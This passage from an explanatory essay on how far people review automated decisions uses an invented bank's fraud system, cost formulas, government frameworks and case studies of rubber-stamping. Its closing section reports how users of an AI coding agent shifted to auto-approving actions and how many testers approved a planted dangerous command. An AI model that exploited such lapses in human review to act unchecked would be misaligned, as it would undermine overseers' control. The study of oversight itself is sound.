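| AMA, medical software | The software's part in interpretation, then the effort a doctor needs to stop the next step | Whether anybody checks a negative result |
| Grades of automation, trains | How few jobs remain for staff on the train | What the control room does |
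| EASA, aviation AI | The move from assistance to teamwork to automation | How quickly a pilot could take over |
| IMO, ships | Mostly where the people are | How much the ship decides by itself |
| Feng and colleagues, AI agents | How little the design involves the user | Whether the user is a human, and what the agent is able to do |

Suppose a supplier offers the invented bank a "level 4" fraud system. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the system would only suggest a freeze, and a reviewer would have to enter it herself. On the scale for agents, it would freeze most accounts alone and ask staff about consequential cases, which the bank and the supplier would have to define. By analogy with J3016, it would freeze accounts without staff on standby and handle its own failures, within the range of accounts the supplier designed it for. On a day with no reviewers, a level 4 system on Sheridan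 and Verplank's scale would freeze none of the 1,000 suspicious accounts, while one on the J3016 scale might freeze all of them.

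## Choosing a level from reliability, error cost and reversibility

A numbered scale describes what a level 4 system does, but not whether a buyer should choose one. That depends on how often the system is wrong, how serious its mistakes are, how many of them a person would catch, and how much of the damage someone could undo later. Designers can weigh these factors with a checklist or a formula, and some governments have written rules for the choice.

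### Two rounds of tests

Parasuraman and colleagues built a design procedure around their four-stage model. The designer chooses which stages to automate and gives each a provisional level. She first checks how the design would affect the people who work with it, then how reliable the automation is and how serious wrong outcomes would be. If she finds a problem in either check, she changes a stage or a level and checks again.

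Parasuraman's *Designing automation for human use* (2000) lists four human effects to check in the first round: mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill. The second round includes checking how easily the automation fits with other systems.

The first round may leave several acceptable levels. Suppose the invented bank found in trials that reviewers worked better with one suggested response than with a bare list of five, but stopped following the cases once freezes went ahead without their approval. That would leave levels 4 and 5. The second round might favour level 4 if the software sometimes froze the wrong account after a reviewer said yes, or level 5 if reviewers made that mistake more often when entering the freeze by hand.

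The procedure has no rule for weighing one criterion against another. If level 6 halves the reviewers' workload but makes them less alert, the designer has to decide which matters more. Parasuraman himself called for research to link these qualitative judgements to quantitative models.

### Comparing a person with a machine

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (2000), by Sheridan and Parasuraman, offers a simple quantitative test for one choice: whether a person or a machine should detect failures. Either can miss a real failure or raise a false alarm. The designer needs both error rates for both candidates, the probability of a failure, and the costs and benefits of wrong and right responses. If right responses cost nothing, the expected cost of giving the job to either candidate is

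*q* · *m* · *M* + (1 − *q*) · *a* · *A*,

where *q* is the probability of a failure, *m* the share of failures the candidate misses, *M* the cost of a miss, *a* the rate of false alarms when nothing is wrong and *A* the cost of a false alarm. The candidate with the lower cost gets the job.

In an invented example, a pump fails in one inspection out of 100. A person misses 10 per cent of the failures and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of normal inspections. An automatic detector misses 2 per cent of the failures but raises a false alarm in 4 per cent of normal inspections. If a miss costs €1,000 and a false alarm €10, the expected cost per inspection is about €1.10 for the person and €0.60 for the detector. If the pump fails only once in 1,000 inspections, the costs are about €0.20 and €0.42, so the person becomes the better choice even though neither one's accuracy has changed.

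The bank, by contrast, intends to keep its fraud system and wants to know whether a person should check the results. People who work with an automatic aid make different mistakes from people who work alone.

In *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Wickens and Dixon (2007) combined results from 20 studies to estimate how reliable a diagnostic aid has to be before it helps. They fitted a line relating the aid's reliability to its benefit, which crossed zero at about 70 per cent reliability. Below that, people did worse with the aid than without one. Reliability mattered more when people had a heavy workload. Since someone who ignored a bad aid would do no worse than without it, this suggests that busy people depend on an aid even when it is poor.

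The 70 per cent figure is an average over many tasks and is better used as a rough warning than as a pass mark. It is also easy to misapply. At the bank, 95 per cent of proposed freezes are correct, but this percentage leaves out the fraudulent accounts the system misses. It would be the same whether the system found nearly all the fraudulent accounts or a tenth of them. Counting every account doesn't help much either, because fraud is so rare that a system that never proposed a freeze would be right about almost every customer.

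### A rule for the bank

The bank's choice can be reduced to three options: freeze accounts with no human review, require approval of each freeze, or freeze at once and review afterwards. The calculation below assumes that the bank can hire enough reviewers to examine every case, so it omits the default outcome for cases that nobody reaches. The letters *p* and *L* have new meanings here, and all values are invented.

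| Letter | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Share of proposed freezes that are mistaken | 0.05 |
| *d* | Share of those mistakes that a reviewer catches | 0.6 |
| *L* | Harm from one wrongful freeze | Varies |
| *r* | Cost of six minutes of review | €4 |
| *D* | Average cost of delay while a freeze waits for approval | €2 |
| *f* | Share of correct freezes that a reviewer wrongly refuses | 0.02 |
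| *B* | Cost of wrongly refusing a correct freeze | €500 |
| *s* | Share of the harm that later correction can undo | 0.95 |

Approval prevents harm only if the freeze is mistaken and the reviewer notices, so its expected benefit per case is *p* · *d* · *L*. The bank pays for the review and the delay in every case. It also loses money when the freeze is correct and the reviewer refuses it anyway, which costs (1 − *p*) · *f* · *B* on average. Approval is therefore better than no review when

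*p* · *d* · *L* > *r* + *D* + (1 − *p*) · *f* · *B*.

Later review involves no delay, because the account freezes immediately, but it recovers only the reversible part of the harm. It is better than no review when

*p* · *d* · *s* · *L* > *r* + (1 − *p*) · *f* · *B*.

With the values in the table, the first condition becomes 0.03*L* > €15.50, or *L* above about €517. The second becomes 0.0285*L* > €13.50, or *L* above about €474. Later review is the cheaper of the two, but it cannot undo 5 per cent of the harm, and this remainder grows with *L*. Approval becomes the better choice when the remainder, *p* · *d* · (1 − *s*) · *L*, exceeds the cost of delay, which happens when *L* is above about €1,333.

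So the bank should not review freezes if a wrongful one does less than about €474 of harm. Between €474 and €1,333 it should review them afterwards, and above €1,333 it should require approval. The next table shows how much the bank and its customers together would gain or lose from each kind of review over a day of 1,000 proposals, compared with no review.

| Harm from a wrongful freeze | Approval | Later review, *s* = 0.95 | Later review, *s* = 0.7 |
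|---|---|---|---|
| €300 | −€6,500 | −€4,950 | −€7,200 |
| €1,000 | +€14,500 | +€15,000 | +€7,500 |
| €2,000 | +€44,500 | +€43,500 | +€28,500 |

If later correction can undo only 70 per cent of the harm, later review is never the best option. Approval beats no review once the harm exceeds about €517. Later review beats no review only above about €643, and approval is better than either at that level. With the other values unchanged, later review is the best choice at some level of harm only if *s* is greater than 13.5/15.5, or about 0.87.

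The bank can partly control reversibility. If faster review raised *s* from 0.7 to 0.95, later review would become the best option over a wide range. A higher cost of delay would also favour later review. If thieves emptied accounts so quickly that waiting for approval cost €10 a case instead of €2, later review would be best between about €643 and €1,111, even with *s* at 0.7.

A reviewer who catches more mistakes is not always worth more, because she may also refuse more correct freezes. Suppose she catches 80 per cent of wrongful freezes but refuses 5 per cent of correct ones, like the reviewers in the earlier illustration of the two-person rule. Her extra refusals let more thieves keep their accounts open, so requiring her approval is worthwhile for the bank only if a wrongful freeze does more than about €744 of harm.

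### Referring only the uncertain cases

All these results apply one policy to every proposal, although the system's confidence probably varies between accounts. C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) works out when a machine that classifies patterns should withhold its answer. If a correct answer costs nothing, an error costs *e* and a referral costs *c*, the machine should refer a case when the chance that its best answer is wrong exceeds *c*/*e*. Chow showed that no other rule produces fewer errors for the same share of referrals.

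At the bank, a referral costs €6, made up of €4 for the review and €2 for the delay. If a wrongful freeze does €300 of harm, Chow's rule would refer any proposal with more than a 2 per cent chance of being wrong. But the rule treats the cost of a referral as fixed, whatever happens to the case afterwards. The bank's reviewer misses 40 per cent of mistakes and refuses some correct freezes. Solving the condition for approval for *p* takes these errors into account:

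*p* > (*r* + *D* + *f* · *B*) / (*d* · *L* + *f* · *B*) = 16/190, or about 8.4 per cent.

Now suppose that 800 of the day's 1,000 proposals each have a 1 per cent chance of being mistaken and the other 200 each have a 21 per cent chance. There would still be 50 mistakes on average, 8 in the larger group and 42 in the smaller. Requiring approval for all 1,000 would lose €6,500 a day, as in the table. Requiring it for only the 200 uncertain ones would gain €4,780 a day and take 20 staff hours instead of 100. About one in five of the proposals reviewed would also be mistaken, instead of one in 20, which might keep the reviewers more alert.

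Referral by confidence works only if the machine's estimates are accurate, so the bank would have to keep checking some confident proposals at random.

### Canada's impact levels

Canadian federal departments choose the human role by completing a questionnaire before they use an automated system for administrative decisions. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in force since 2019, has four impact levels. In the text as it stood in April 2024, they worked like this:

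| Level | Impact | Typical reversibility and duration | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Reversible and brief | None required in individual decisions |
| II | Moderate | Likely reversible and short-term | None required in individual decisions |
| III | High | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | Set points for intervention, and a human makes the final decision |
| IV | Very high | Irreversible and perpetual | The same as at level III |

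The Government of Canada amended its Directive on Automated Decision-Making in June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The directive still has four levels, with more human involvement at the higher ones. The government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* states that the directive also covers systems that only support an official's decision.

This resembles the bank's rule. A department can leave easily reversible decisions to a machine and correct them later, but decisions that are hard to reverse need human involvement before they are made. At every level, departments must also offer any applicable ways to challenge a decision.

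Reversibility and expected duration are two of several factors that determine a system's level in the current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, dated May 2026. An earlier official description of the tool stated that these two factors distinguished the levels. The current tool's 65 risk questions carry up to 169 points, and a system's total as a percentage of that maximum determines its level. Questions about impact carry at most 52 points, compared with 55 for questions about data. A system with the worst possible answers on impact and no points elsewhere would score 31 per cent, which is level II. A real system would also collect points in other areas, but irreversible harm is not enough by itself to require a human decision.

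A department can also deduct 15 per cent from its raw score if it earns at least 80 per cent of the points for measures that manage risk, such as consultation and data quality. A system with 98 points, or 58 per cent, would then drop to about 49 per cent, and from level III to level II. Under the 2024 text, a human would no longer be required to make the final decision. Dropping that requirement is reasonable if the measures make errors rarer, but they don't make the remaining errors easier to reverse.

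A department that does not know the answer to a question is instructed to select the option with the lowest score. A system can therefore require less human involvement because the department knows less about it. A cautious rule would require more human involvement in that case, at least until somebody had measured how often the system was wrong.

### Singapore's two frameworks

Singapore's voluntary 2020 *Model AI Governance Framework* asks organisations to consider the probability and severity of harm, which correspond to *p* and *L* in the bank's rule. It also mentions the nature of the harm, whether it is reversible, and whether involving a human is feasible. The organisation then chooses among a human in the loop, who has to act before a decision takes effect; a human "over the loop", who monitors and can take control; and a human out of the loop.

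The framework treats feasibility as a separate question, which comparing only probability and severity would miss. A stock trader cannot approve each order in a system that makes thousands of trades a second, however large the possible loss. It would be better to limit what the system may trade or not to use it.

In January 2026 Singapore added a framework for AI agents that builds on its earlier one, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The June update of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) applies the choice of level to individual actions instead of whole systems. The seriousness of an error depends partly on whether it can be reversed. An agent that books a meeting at the wrong time can move it, but it cannot take back an email to a customer.

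IMDA, the government body responsible for the framework, recommends human approval for high-stakes actions and for irreversible ones, such as making payments or permanently deleting data. It also recommends approval when an agent behaves unusually, for example by choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. This last recommendation resembles Chow's rule, except that an unusual action isn't necessarily likely to be a mistake. If nobody is available to approve an action, IMDA advises that the system refuse it by default.

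In one of the framework's case studies, Dayos, an automation company, scored each type of internal IT request by how serious and how reversible a mistake would be, and by how feasible human oversight was. About 60 per cent of requests, including password resets, fell into the lowest tier. An agent handles these without an engineer, although the employee who made the request confirms the solution, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30 per cent, such as failed connections between systems, the agent proposes a repair, which an engineer must approve. The agent has no role in the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes.

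Reversing an action does not always undo its harm, so Dayos is wrong to conclude that errors in the lowest tier cause no lasting damage just because every action there is reversible. An engineer can cancel a password reset in seconds, but if the agent gave the new password to an intruder, cancelling it does not recover the files he has already copied. Two weeks between audits is a long time in such a case. The value of *s* depends on how much of the harm somebody can undo, and when, so a reversible action can still have a low *s*.

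### What the calculation leaves out

The formula assumes that *p* is known, but the bank would have to estimate it. Suppose an auditor examines a random 100 freezes and finds five mistakes. By the usual statistical standard, that result is compatible with a true error rate of about 2 to 11 per cent. At 2 per cent, approval is better than no review only if a wrongful freeze does more than about €1,320 of harm; at 11 per cent, the threshold is about €230. A week of sampling would narrow the range if the error rate stayed constant that week and the auditor recognised every mistake.

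The reviewer's success rate, *d*, is harder to measure. IMDA suggests tracking how often people overrule an agent, because a low rate may mean that they approve everything without thinking. The invented reviewers refuse 49 proposals a day, of which 30 are mistaken and 19 are correct. Refusing 49 proposals at random would produce the same override rate but catch only two or three mistakes. To distinguish careful review from random refusal, the bank needs somebody to re-examine a sample of both refusals and approvals. The Government of Canada's draft *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that departments document human overrides along with complaints and unexpected impacts, which would provide some of the evidence needed.

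The values also depend on one another. A reviewer may catch 60 per cent of mistakes in a test set but a much smaller share of the system's own mistakes, because cases that mislead the software often mislead people too. She may also become less watchful as the software improves. If the error rate fell to 1 per cent and *d* stayed at 0.6, approval would pay only above €2,650. If *d* fell to 0.4 because mistakes became so rare, the figure would rise to €3,975. Better automation can therefore weaken the case for a human check both by leaving fewer mistakes and by making people worse at finding them.

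Mistakes can also happen together. A fault that wrongly freezes 500 accounts in one morning has the same expected cost in the formula as 500 separate mistakes over ten days. But 500 customers would ring the bank at once, most would wait longer for help, and the bank could undo a smaller share of the harm. IMDA also warns about errors that spread from one step to the next, such as an invented stock figure that leads an agent to order far too many goods. An average cost per decision doesn't account for either danger. The bank might want to limit the number of freezes an hour, even if the formula recommends no review.

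Another problem is that the person choosing the arrangement may not be the one harmed by its mistakes. The bank pays for reviews and loses money to fraud, but most of the harm from a wrongful freeze falls on the customer. Suppose the harm totals €1,500, of which the bank bears €100 in handling the complaint. If the bank counts the full harm, it should require approval. If it counts only its own €100, it should review nothing. The formula is correct in both cases, so a regulator would have to make sure that the bank includes the harm to its customers.

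Even the full harm is an average across customers. A wealthy customer may barely notice a frozen account, while someone living from one wage payment to the next may be unable to buy food. The bank could calculate a separate *L* for accounts that receive wages and require approval only for those, but it would then have to decide whether €100 of harm should count for more when the customer is poor than when the customer is rich.

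If the law requires a bank to provide a human assessor, the bank cannot remove her because the harm falls €10 below a threshold. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and in July 2025 the Dutch data protection authority published guidance on meaningful human intervention under it. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* notes that the guidance requires human assessors to consider relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs.

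Where a customer has a right to have someone hear her explanation, the bank has to rule out the arrangements that violate that right first, and can use the formula only to choose among the rest. Assigning a very large cost to breaching the right would not be enough to protect it. If the fraud system never made a mistake, *p* would be zero and any review would have no benefit under the formula, whatever the value of *L*, even though the customer might still be entitled to one.

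## How decision support becomes automated decision-making

Automation creep happens when a system meant to advise gradually comes to determine the decision, without any formal change to its role. A bank can carefully choose how its staff and a system share decisions, and a year later have a different arrangement that nobody chose. When a bank openly decides to automate, somebody with the authority to do so changes the rule on a known date. Staff, customers and regulators can find out about the change and object to it, and the bank has a reason to test the system first. Automation creep may also lead to a good arrangement, but nobody has checked it, and the bank still tells customers that people decide.

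### Five changes under one policy

Suppose the invented bank's written policy requires a reviewer to examine every proposed freeze and forbids any freeze without her approval. At first, the bank follows this policy. Ten reviewers spend six minutes on each of the day's 1,000 proposals and catch 30 of the 50 mistaken ones. The bank then makes five changes that don't require it to rewrite the policy.

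It begins by halving the team to five and setting a target of 20 cases an hour for each reviewer. Approving a case at a glance takes one minute, while examining it still takes six. To meet the target, a reviewer can examine only eight of the 20 cases and must approve the other 12 at a glance. If she picks the eight at random, the team now catches about 12 mistaken freezes a day instead of 30. The target indirectly encourages reviewers to agree with the computer, because disagreeing takes longer.

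Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare claimants' reported incomes with tax records and issued debt notices. According to the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many processed them without proper review, partly because performance targets put volume ahead of accuracy.

Next, the bank asks reviewers to explain in writing every freeze they refuse. This may discourage careless refusals, but it also gives an unsure reviewer a reason to approve, because writing the note takes four minutes and approving takes one click. Refusing also gives her manager a written explanation to question, which approving does not.

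To save its staff typing, the bank then has the form open with "freeze" already selected and a reason filled in, and submit automatically when the reviewer closes the file. Once she opens a file, the freeze no longer needs her approval and goes ahead unless she vetoes it. If she answers the telephone and then closes the file unread, the account freezes.

Skill declines more slowly, for the reasons Bainbridge gave. After a few years, most of the reviewers have never looked for fraud without a score. They may sense that a proposal is wrong but approve it because they cannot explain why. *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) describes people who become complacent, over-reliant or unduly diffident when they work with a reliable system.

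Finally, another department connects the bank's card system directly to the fraud score, so a customer's card stops working as soon as the score passes the threshold, even if a reviewer later refuses the freeze. The reviewer hasn't deferred to the computer, but her decision no longer controls what happens to the customer. The policy mentions only freezes, so it doesn't cover the card.

At the bank, a manager set a target, an auditor asked for notes and a designer improved a form, but none of them was deciding who should have the final say over an account.

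### Quasi-automation

In *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019), technology policy researcher Ben Wagner used the term "quasi-automation" for otherwise fully automated systems in which people only rubber-stamp the results. Automation creep can lead to quasi-automation, but a company can also design a system this way from the start.

Some legal protections apply only to fully automated decisions, and Wagner was concerned that a company may be able to avoid them by adding an employee with no real influence. That employee may then take the blame for the machine's mistakes. One of his examples was border searches, in which algorithms use passenger records and social media data to identify possible criminals. Officers can in theory ignore a match, but Wagner thought it highly unlikely that they would, partly because police also use the searches to test the algorithm. He relied partly on conversations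 with people who knew the work, which is weaker evidence than a count of searches.

He proposed seven criteria for recognising quasi-automation. It is more likely when the person has:

- little time for the task;
- few relevant qualifications;
- heavy legal liability if something goes wrong;
- little support, such as psychological help with disturbing material;
- to adapt to the system, instead of the system serving her;
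- no access to some of the relevant information;
- no authority to change the result, or authority that she rarely uses.

The liability criterion is the least obvious. Wagner reasoned that if an organisation makes someone liable for a system she barely controls, it may have put her there mainly to take the liability. The criteria have no weights or cut-offs, so they can show that the bank has moved towards quasi-automation but not exactly when it reached it.

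In September 2025, the EDPS proposed "a presumption of automation by default" where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations. The organisation should treat the system as if it operated by itself, and apply effective human oversight. The invented bank would then have to plan for 50 wrongful freezes a day, instead of assuming that reviewers would catch most of them. The EDPS does not define heavy reliance. It presents the presumption as good practice rather than a legal interpretation, and does not claim that every system that makes recommendations is automated decision-making.

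In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation. The case, C-634/21, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that supplies lenders with scores for how likely people are to repay. The court held that the score counts as a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract with the person. Otherwise the agency could have claimed that it only calculated a number, and the lender could have claimed that its own staff made the decision.

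### Poland's job centres

In 2014 Poland's job centres began using software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. About a third fell into the third profile, for which most centres offered little. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, the government originally meant the software to advise staff, who would have the final say.

Counsellors seldom used that power. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, cite ministry figures showing that counsellors changed the computer's profile in 0.58 per cent of cases. About half (49.3 per cent) had done so at least once. Each counsellor had 234 unemployed people on average, so the rate is equivalent to one or two changes per caseload.

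Several of the changes at the invented bank had real equivalents here. A counsellor who changed a profile had to type a justification, and the software displayed a reminder that it recorded every change. The average interview in December 2014 lasted 5.2 minutes, although the software required answers to 24 questions, eight of which it filled in from existing records. According to AlgorithmWatch, staff feared repercussions if somebody later questioned a decision. The EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes.

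The counsellors still influenced the results, because they chose which answers to enter. One question asked what made it difficult for the person to take up work, and homelessness was not among its 22 possible answers. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that some counsellors ticked "too much competition" for a homeless person, while others looked for a related difficulty, such as poor health. Some made sure the person ended up in the third profile whatever the software calculated.

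The override rate of 0.58 per cent understates how much the staff affected the profiles, because a counsellor who has already adjusted the answers doesn't need to override the result. But this influence didn't necessarily give unemployed people a proper human decision. They couldn't see which answers the counsellor had ticked, some didn't know they were being profiled, and none could appeal against the profile.

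The government decided to scrap the system by December 2019, after the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament should have set out in law what data the system used. The ruling was about the data, so it did not settle whether such rare disagreement was acceptable.

### RisCanvi and HART

Prisons in Catalonia, Spain, use a protocol called RisCanvi to estimate an inmate's risk of reoffending. Professionals make the final decision on parole and may disagree with the estimate. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports that the professionals' evaluation seems to match the algorithm's in the great majority of cases. The Eticas Foundation, which has examined the system, reports that people seem to accept the algorithm's result by default in most cases.

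Eticas cites an official study that included 410 prisoners with RisCanvi assessments who received temporary release in 2010. Of those rated at high or medium risk of a violent offence, 42.7 per cent did not reoffend. A medium risk means that many people will not reoffend, so the figure is weaker evidence against the tool than it may seem. It does show how much could depend on a rating that staff accept without question.

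A later audit by the Spanish firm Dribia used data from 2015 to 2020. Euronews (2024) reports that the audit found no "serious discriminatory biases" by age, gender or nationality, but that the algorithm failed to detect that inmates under 30 who had been violent in prison were likely to reoffend. A professional who knew about the violence might have corrected such an estimate, but only if she was willing to override the algorithm.

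Sometimes there is no current estimate to follow. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports that 5,785 of the 7,302 Catalan prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022 had no valid assessment at the time, because staff had not yet done one or the last one had expired after six months.

In England, Durham Constabulary used the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) until 2021. *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* explains that HART helped custody officers judge the risk that a suspect would reoffend, and that suspects with a moderate risk could join a programme called Checkpoint instead of being prosecuted. The EDPS describes HART as a classic case of people deferring to a machine, but gives no figure for how often officers followed it. Data on how many people the force sent to Checkpoint or prosecuted after an assessment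 would help to settle the matter, but the force has not released it, according to Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police*. The published evidence therefore establishes that HART could have determined many of these decisions, but not whether it did.

### When people agree because the system is right

Rare disagreement may only show that the system is usually right. At the invented bank, 950 of the 1,000 proposed freezes are correct, so a perfect reviewer would approve 95 per cent of them. The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in which police followed the recommendation in 95 per cent of cases. Careful officers using a good system could produce that figure, but so could careless officers using a bad one. Wagner's seventh criterion has the same weakness, because a careful person has reason to disagree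 less often as the system improves.

There is also evidence that people who disagree with a tool more often don't necessarily decide better. American federal probation officers can change a risk tool's rating of a person they supervise. *Risk Assessment Overrides*, by Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, found that these changes did not improve prediction. Castillo Ocaranza, who has studied RisCanvi, says it is about as accurate as human experts, useful for consistent decisions and more lenient than the experts tend to be.

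In a two-year pilot in Durham, officers and HART each rated the risk of the same suspects. Thompson (2022), in *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*, reports that of the suspects who returned to custody for a serious offence within two years, HART had rated 89.8 per cent as high-risk and the officers 81.2 per cent. A tool that rated every suspect as high-risk would score 100 per cent on this measure, so a fair comparison should also include the share of the remaining suspects whom each rated as high-risk.

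The objection is less convincing for Poland, where counsellors changed only 0.58 per cent of profiles. If they noticed 60 per cent of wrong profiles and never changed a correct one, the software would have to have been right about 99 per cent of the time. That accuracy seems unlikely for a questionnaire with no answer for homelessness, and AlgorithmWatch reports that 80 per cent of local job centres wanted the system changed.

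Planted errors provide a more direct test. The bank could prepare 30 files of innocent customers and mix them with the real proposals. If reviewers refuse 18 of them, they catch about 60 per cent of such mistakes, though with only 30 files the true rate could plausibly be from 41 to 77 per cent. If they refuse only two, their high approval rate is no evidence that they are checking. The planted files have to resemble the system's real mistakes, because obvious ones would make the reviewers look better than they are. Airport security uses this method. It projects fictional threats into X-ray images of luggage and tells the screeners at once whether they missed one.

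The bank could also have reviewers decide before they see the score. Suppose they judge 200 accounts that the system wants to freeze, mixed in with ordinary accounts so that they can't tell which are which. Ten of the 200 belong to innocent customers. The results, again invented, might be:

| | Innocent accounts left open | Fraudulent accounts left open |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers decide before seeing the score | 10 of 10 | 30 of 190 |
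| Reviewers see the proposal first | 6 of 10 | 4 of 190 |

When reviewers see the proposal first, they disagree with it in ten cases instead of 40. In 26 of the 30 cases where the proposal changes their answer, they freeze a fraudulent account that they would have left open. In the other four, they freeze an innocent customer's account. The reviewers agree with the system partly because it is mostly right and partly because they defer to it too much.

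Another way to test whether people agree with advice because it is good is to see whether they agree less often when it is worse. The EDPS describes a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 professionals made hiring or lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system that wasn't. The researchers did not find that participants followed the fair recommendations more often than the unfair ones.

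### From approving each step to letting the agent run

People who use AI agents can go through a similar change within weeks. Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs computer code. By default, it originally asked users to approve each action, but they could let it proceed without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent.

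Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. (A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users still oversee the agent, but have moved from approving each action to monitoring the work, and have learnt when to step in.

This can be a reasonable thing to learn. If a user has carefully read 500 commands and found none dangerous, the true share of dangerous commands is probably below 3/500, or 0.6 per cent, provided her future work resembles her past work. She may sensibly focus on the plan instead. Most mistakes can also be put right. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of the actions agents took through its public programming interface, which covers more than Claude Code, were irreversible. But if she approved the 500 commands without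 reading them, she has learnt little about the agent's safety.

The interruption figures don't show which of these happened. People interrupted for many reasons, such as to add missing context or because the agent was slow. An agent that runs longer without asking also gives its user more chances to interrupt. And users who reach 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start, while those who disliked it may have left.

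Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of requests for permission to run a command but rejected 39 per cent of the agent's plans. To find out whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

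Most of the 97 per cent may have been correct approvals, since most commands are harmless, but this test suggests that many people would also have approved a harmful one. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also used the results to justify changing its product so that software checks actions and blocks those it classifies as risky. The test did not measure whether experienced users monitoring a running agent would have stopped the dangerous command, so it does not refute Anthropic's earlier interpretation.

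The company announced that the new setting would become the default for several kinds of subscription on 14 August 2026, though users could choose a different setting. This was an open decision to automate, but many users had already been moving in the same direction one setting at a time. Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of users had at some point bypassed the permission requests or told the agent not to ask again about running commands. Some had also exempted every command that used a particular programming language, which in practice let the agent run almost anything.

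Users who stop approving each step need other ways to supervise. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to describe three: steering the agent beforehand, monitoring it as it runs and auditing its work afterwards. It considers all three, which resemble Baum and Laux's forms of oversight, necessary but limited. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues interviewed 18 senior practitioners for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) and concluded that a higher level of oversight is not inherently better. They propose matching the level of oversight to the authority an organisation gives the AI, but have not yet tested this quantitatively.

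A programmer who lets an agent run on her own project suffers much of the harm if she has misjudged it, and often finds out when the code fails. The bank's reviewers might also conclude from experience that most proposals don't need reading, but a wrongful freeze has few consequences for them, and they may never hear about it.
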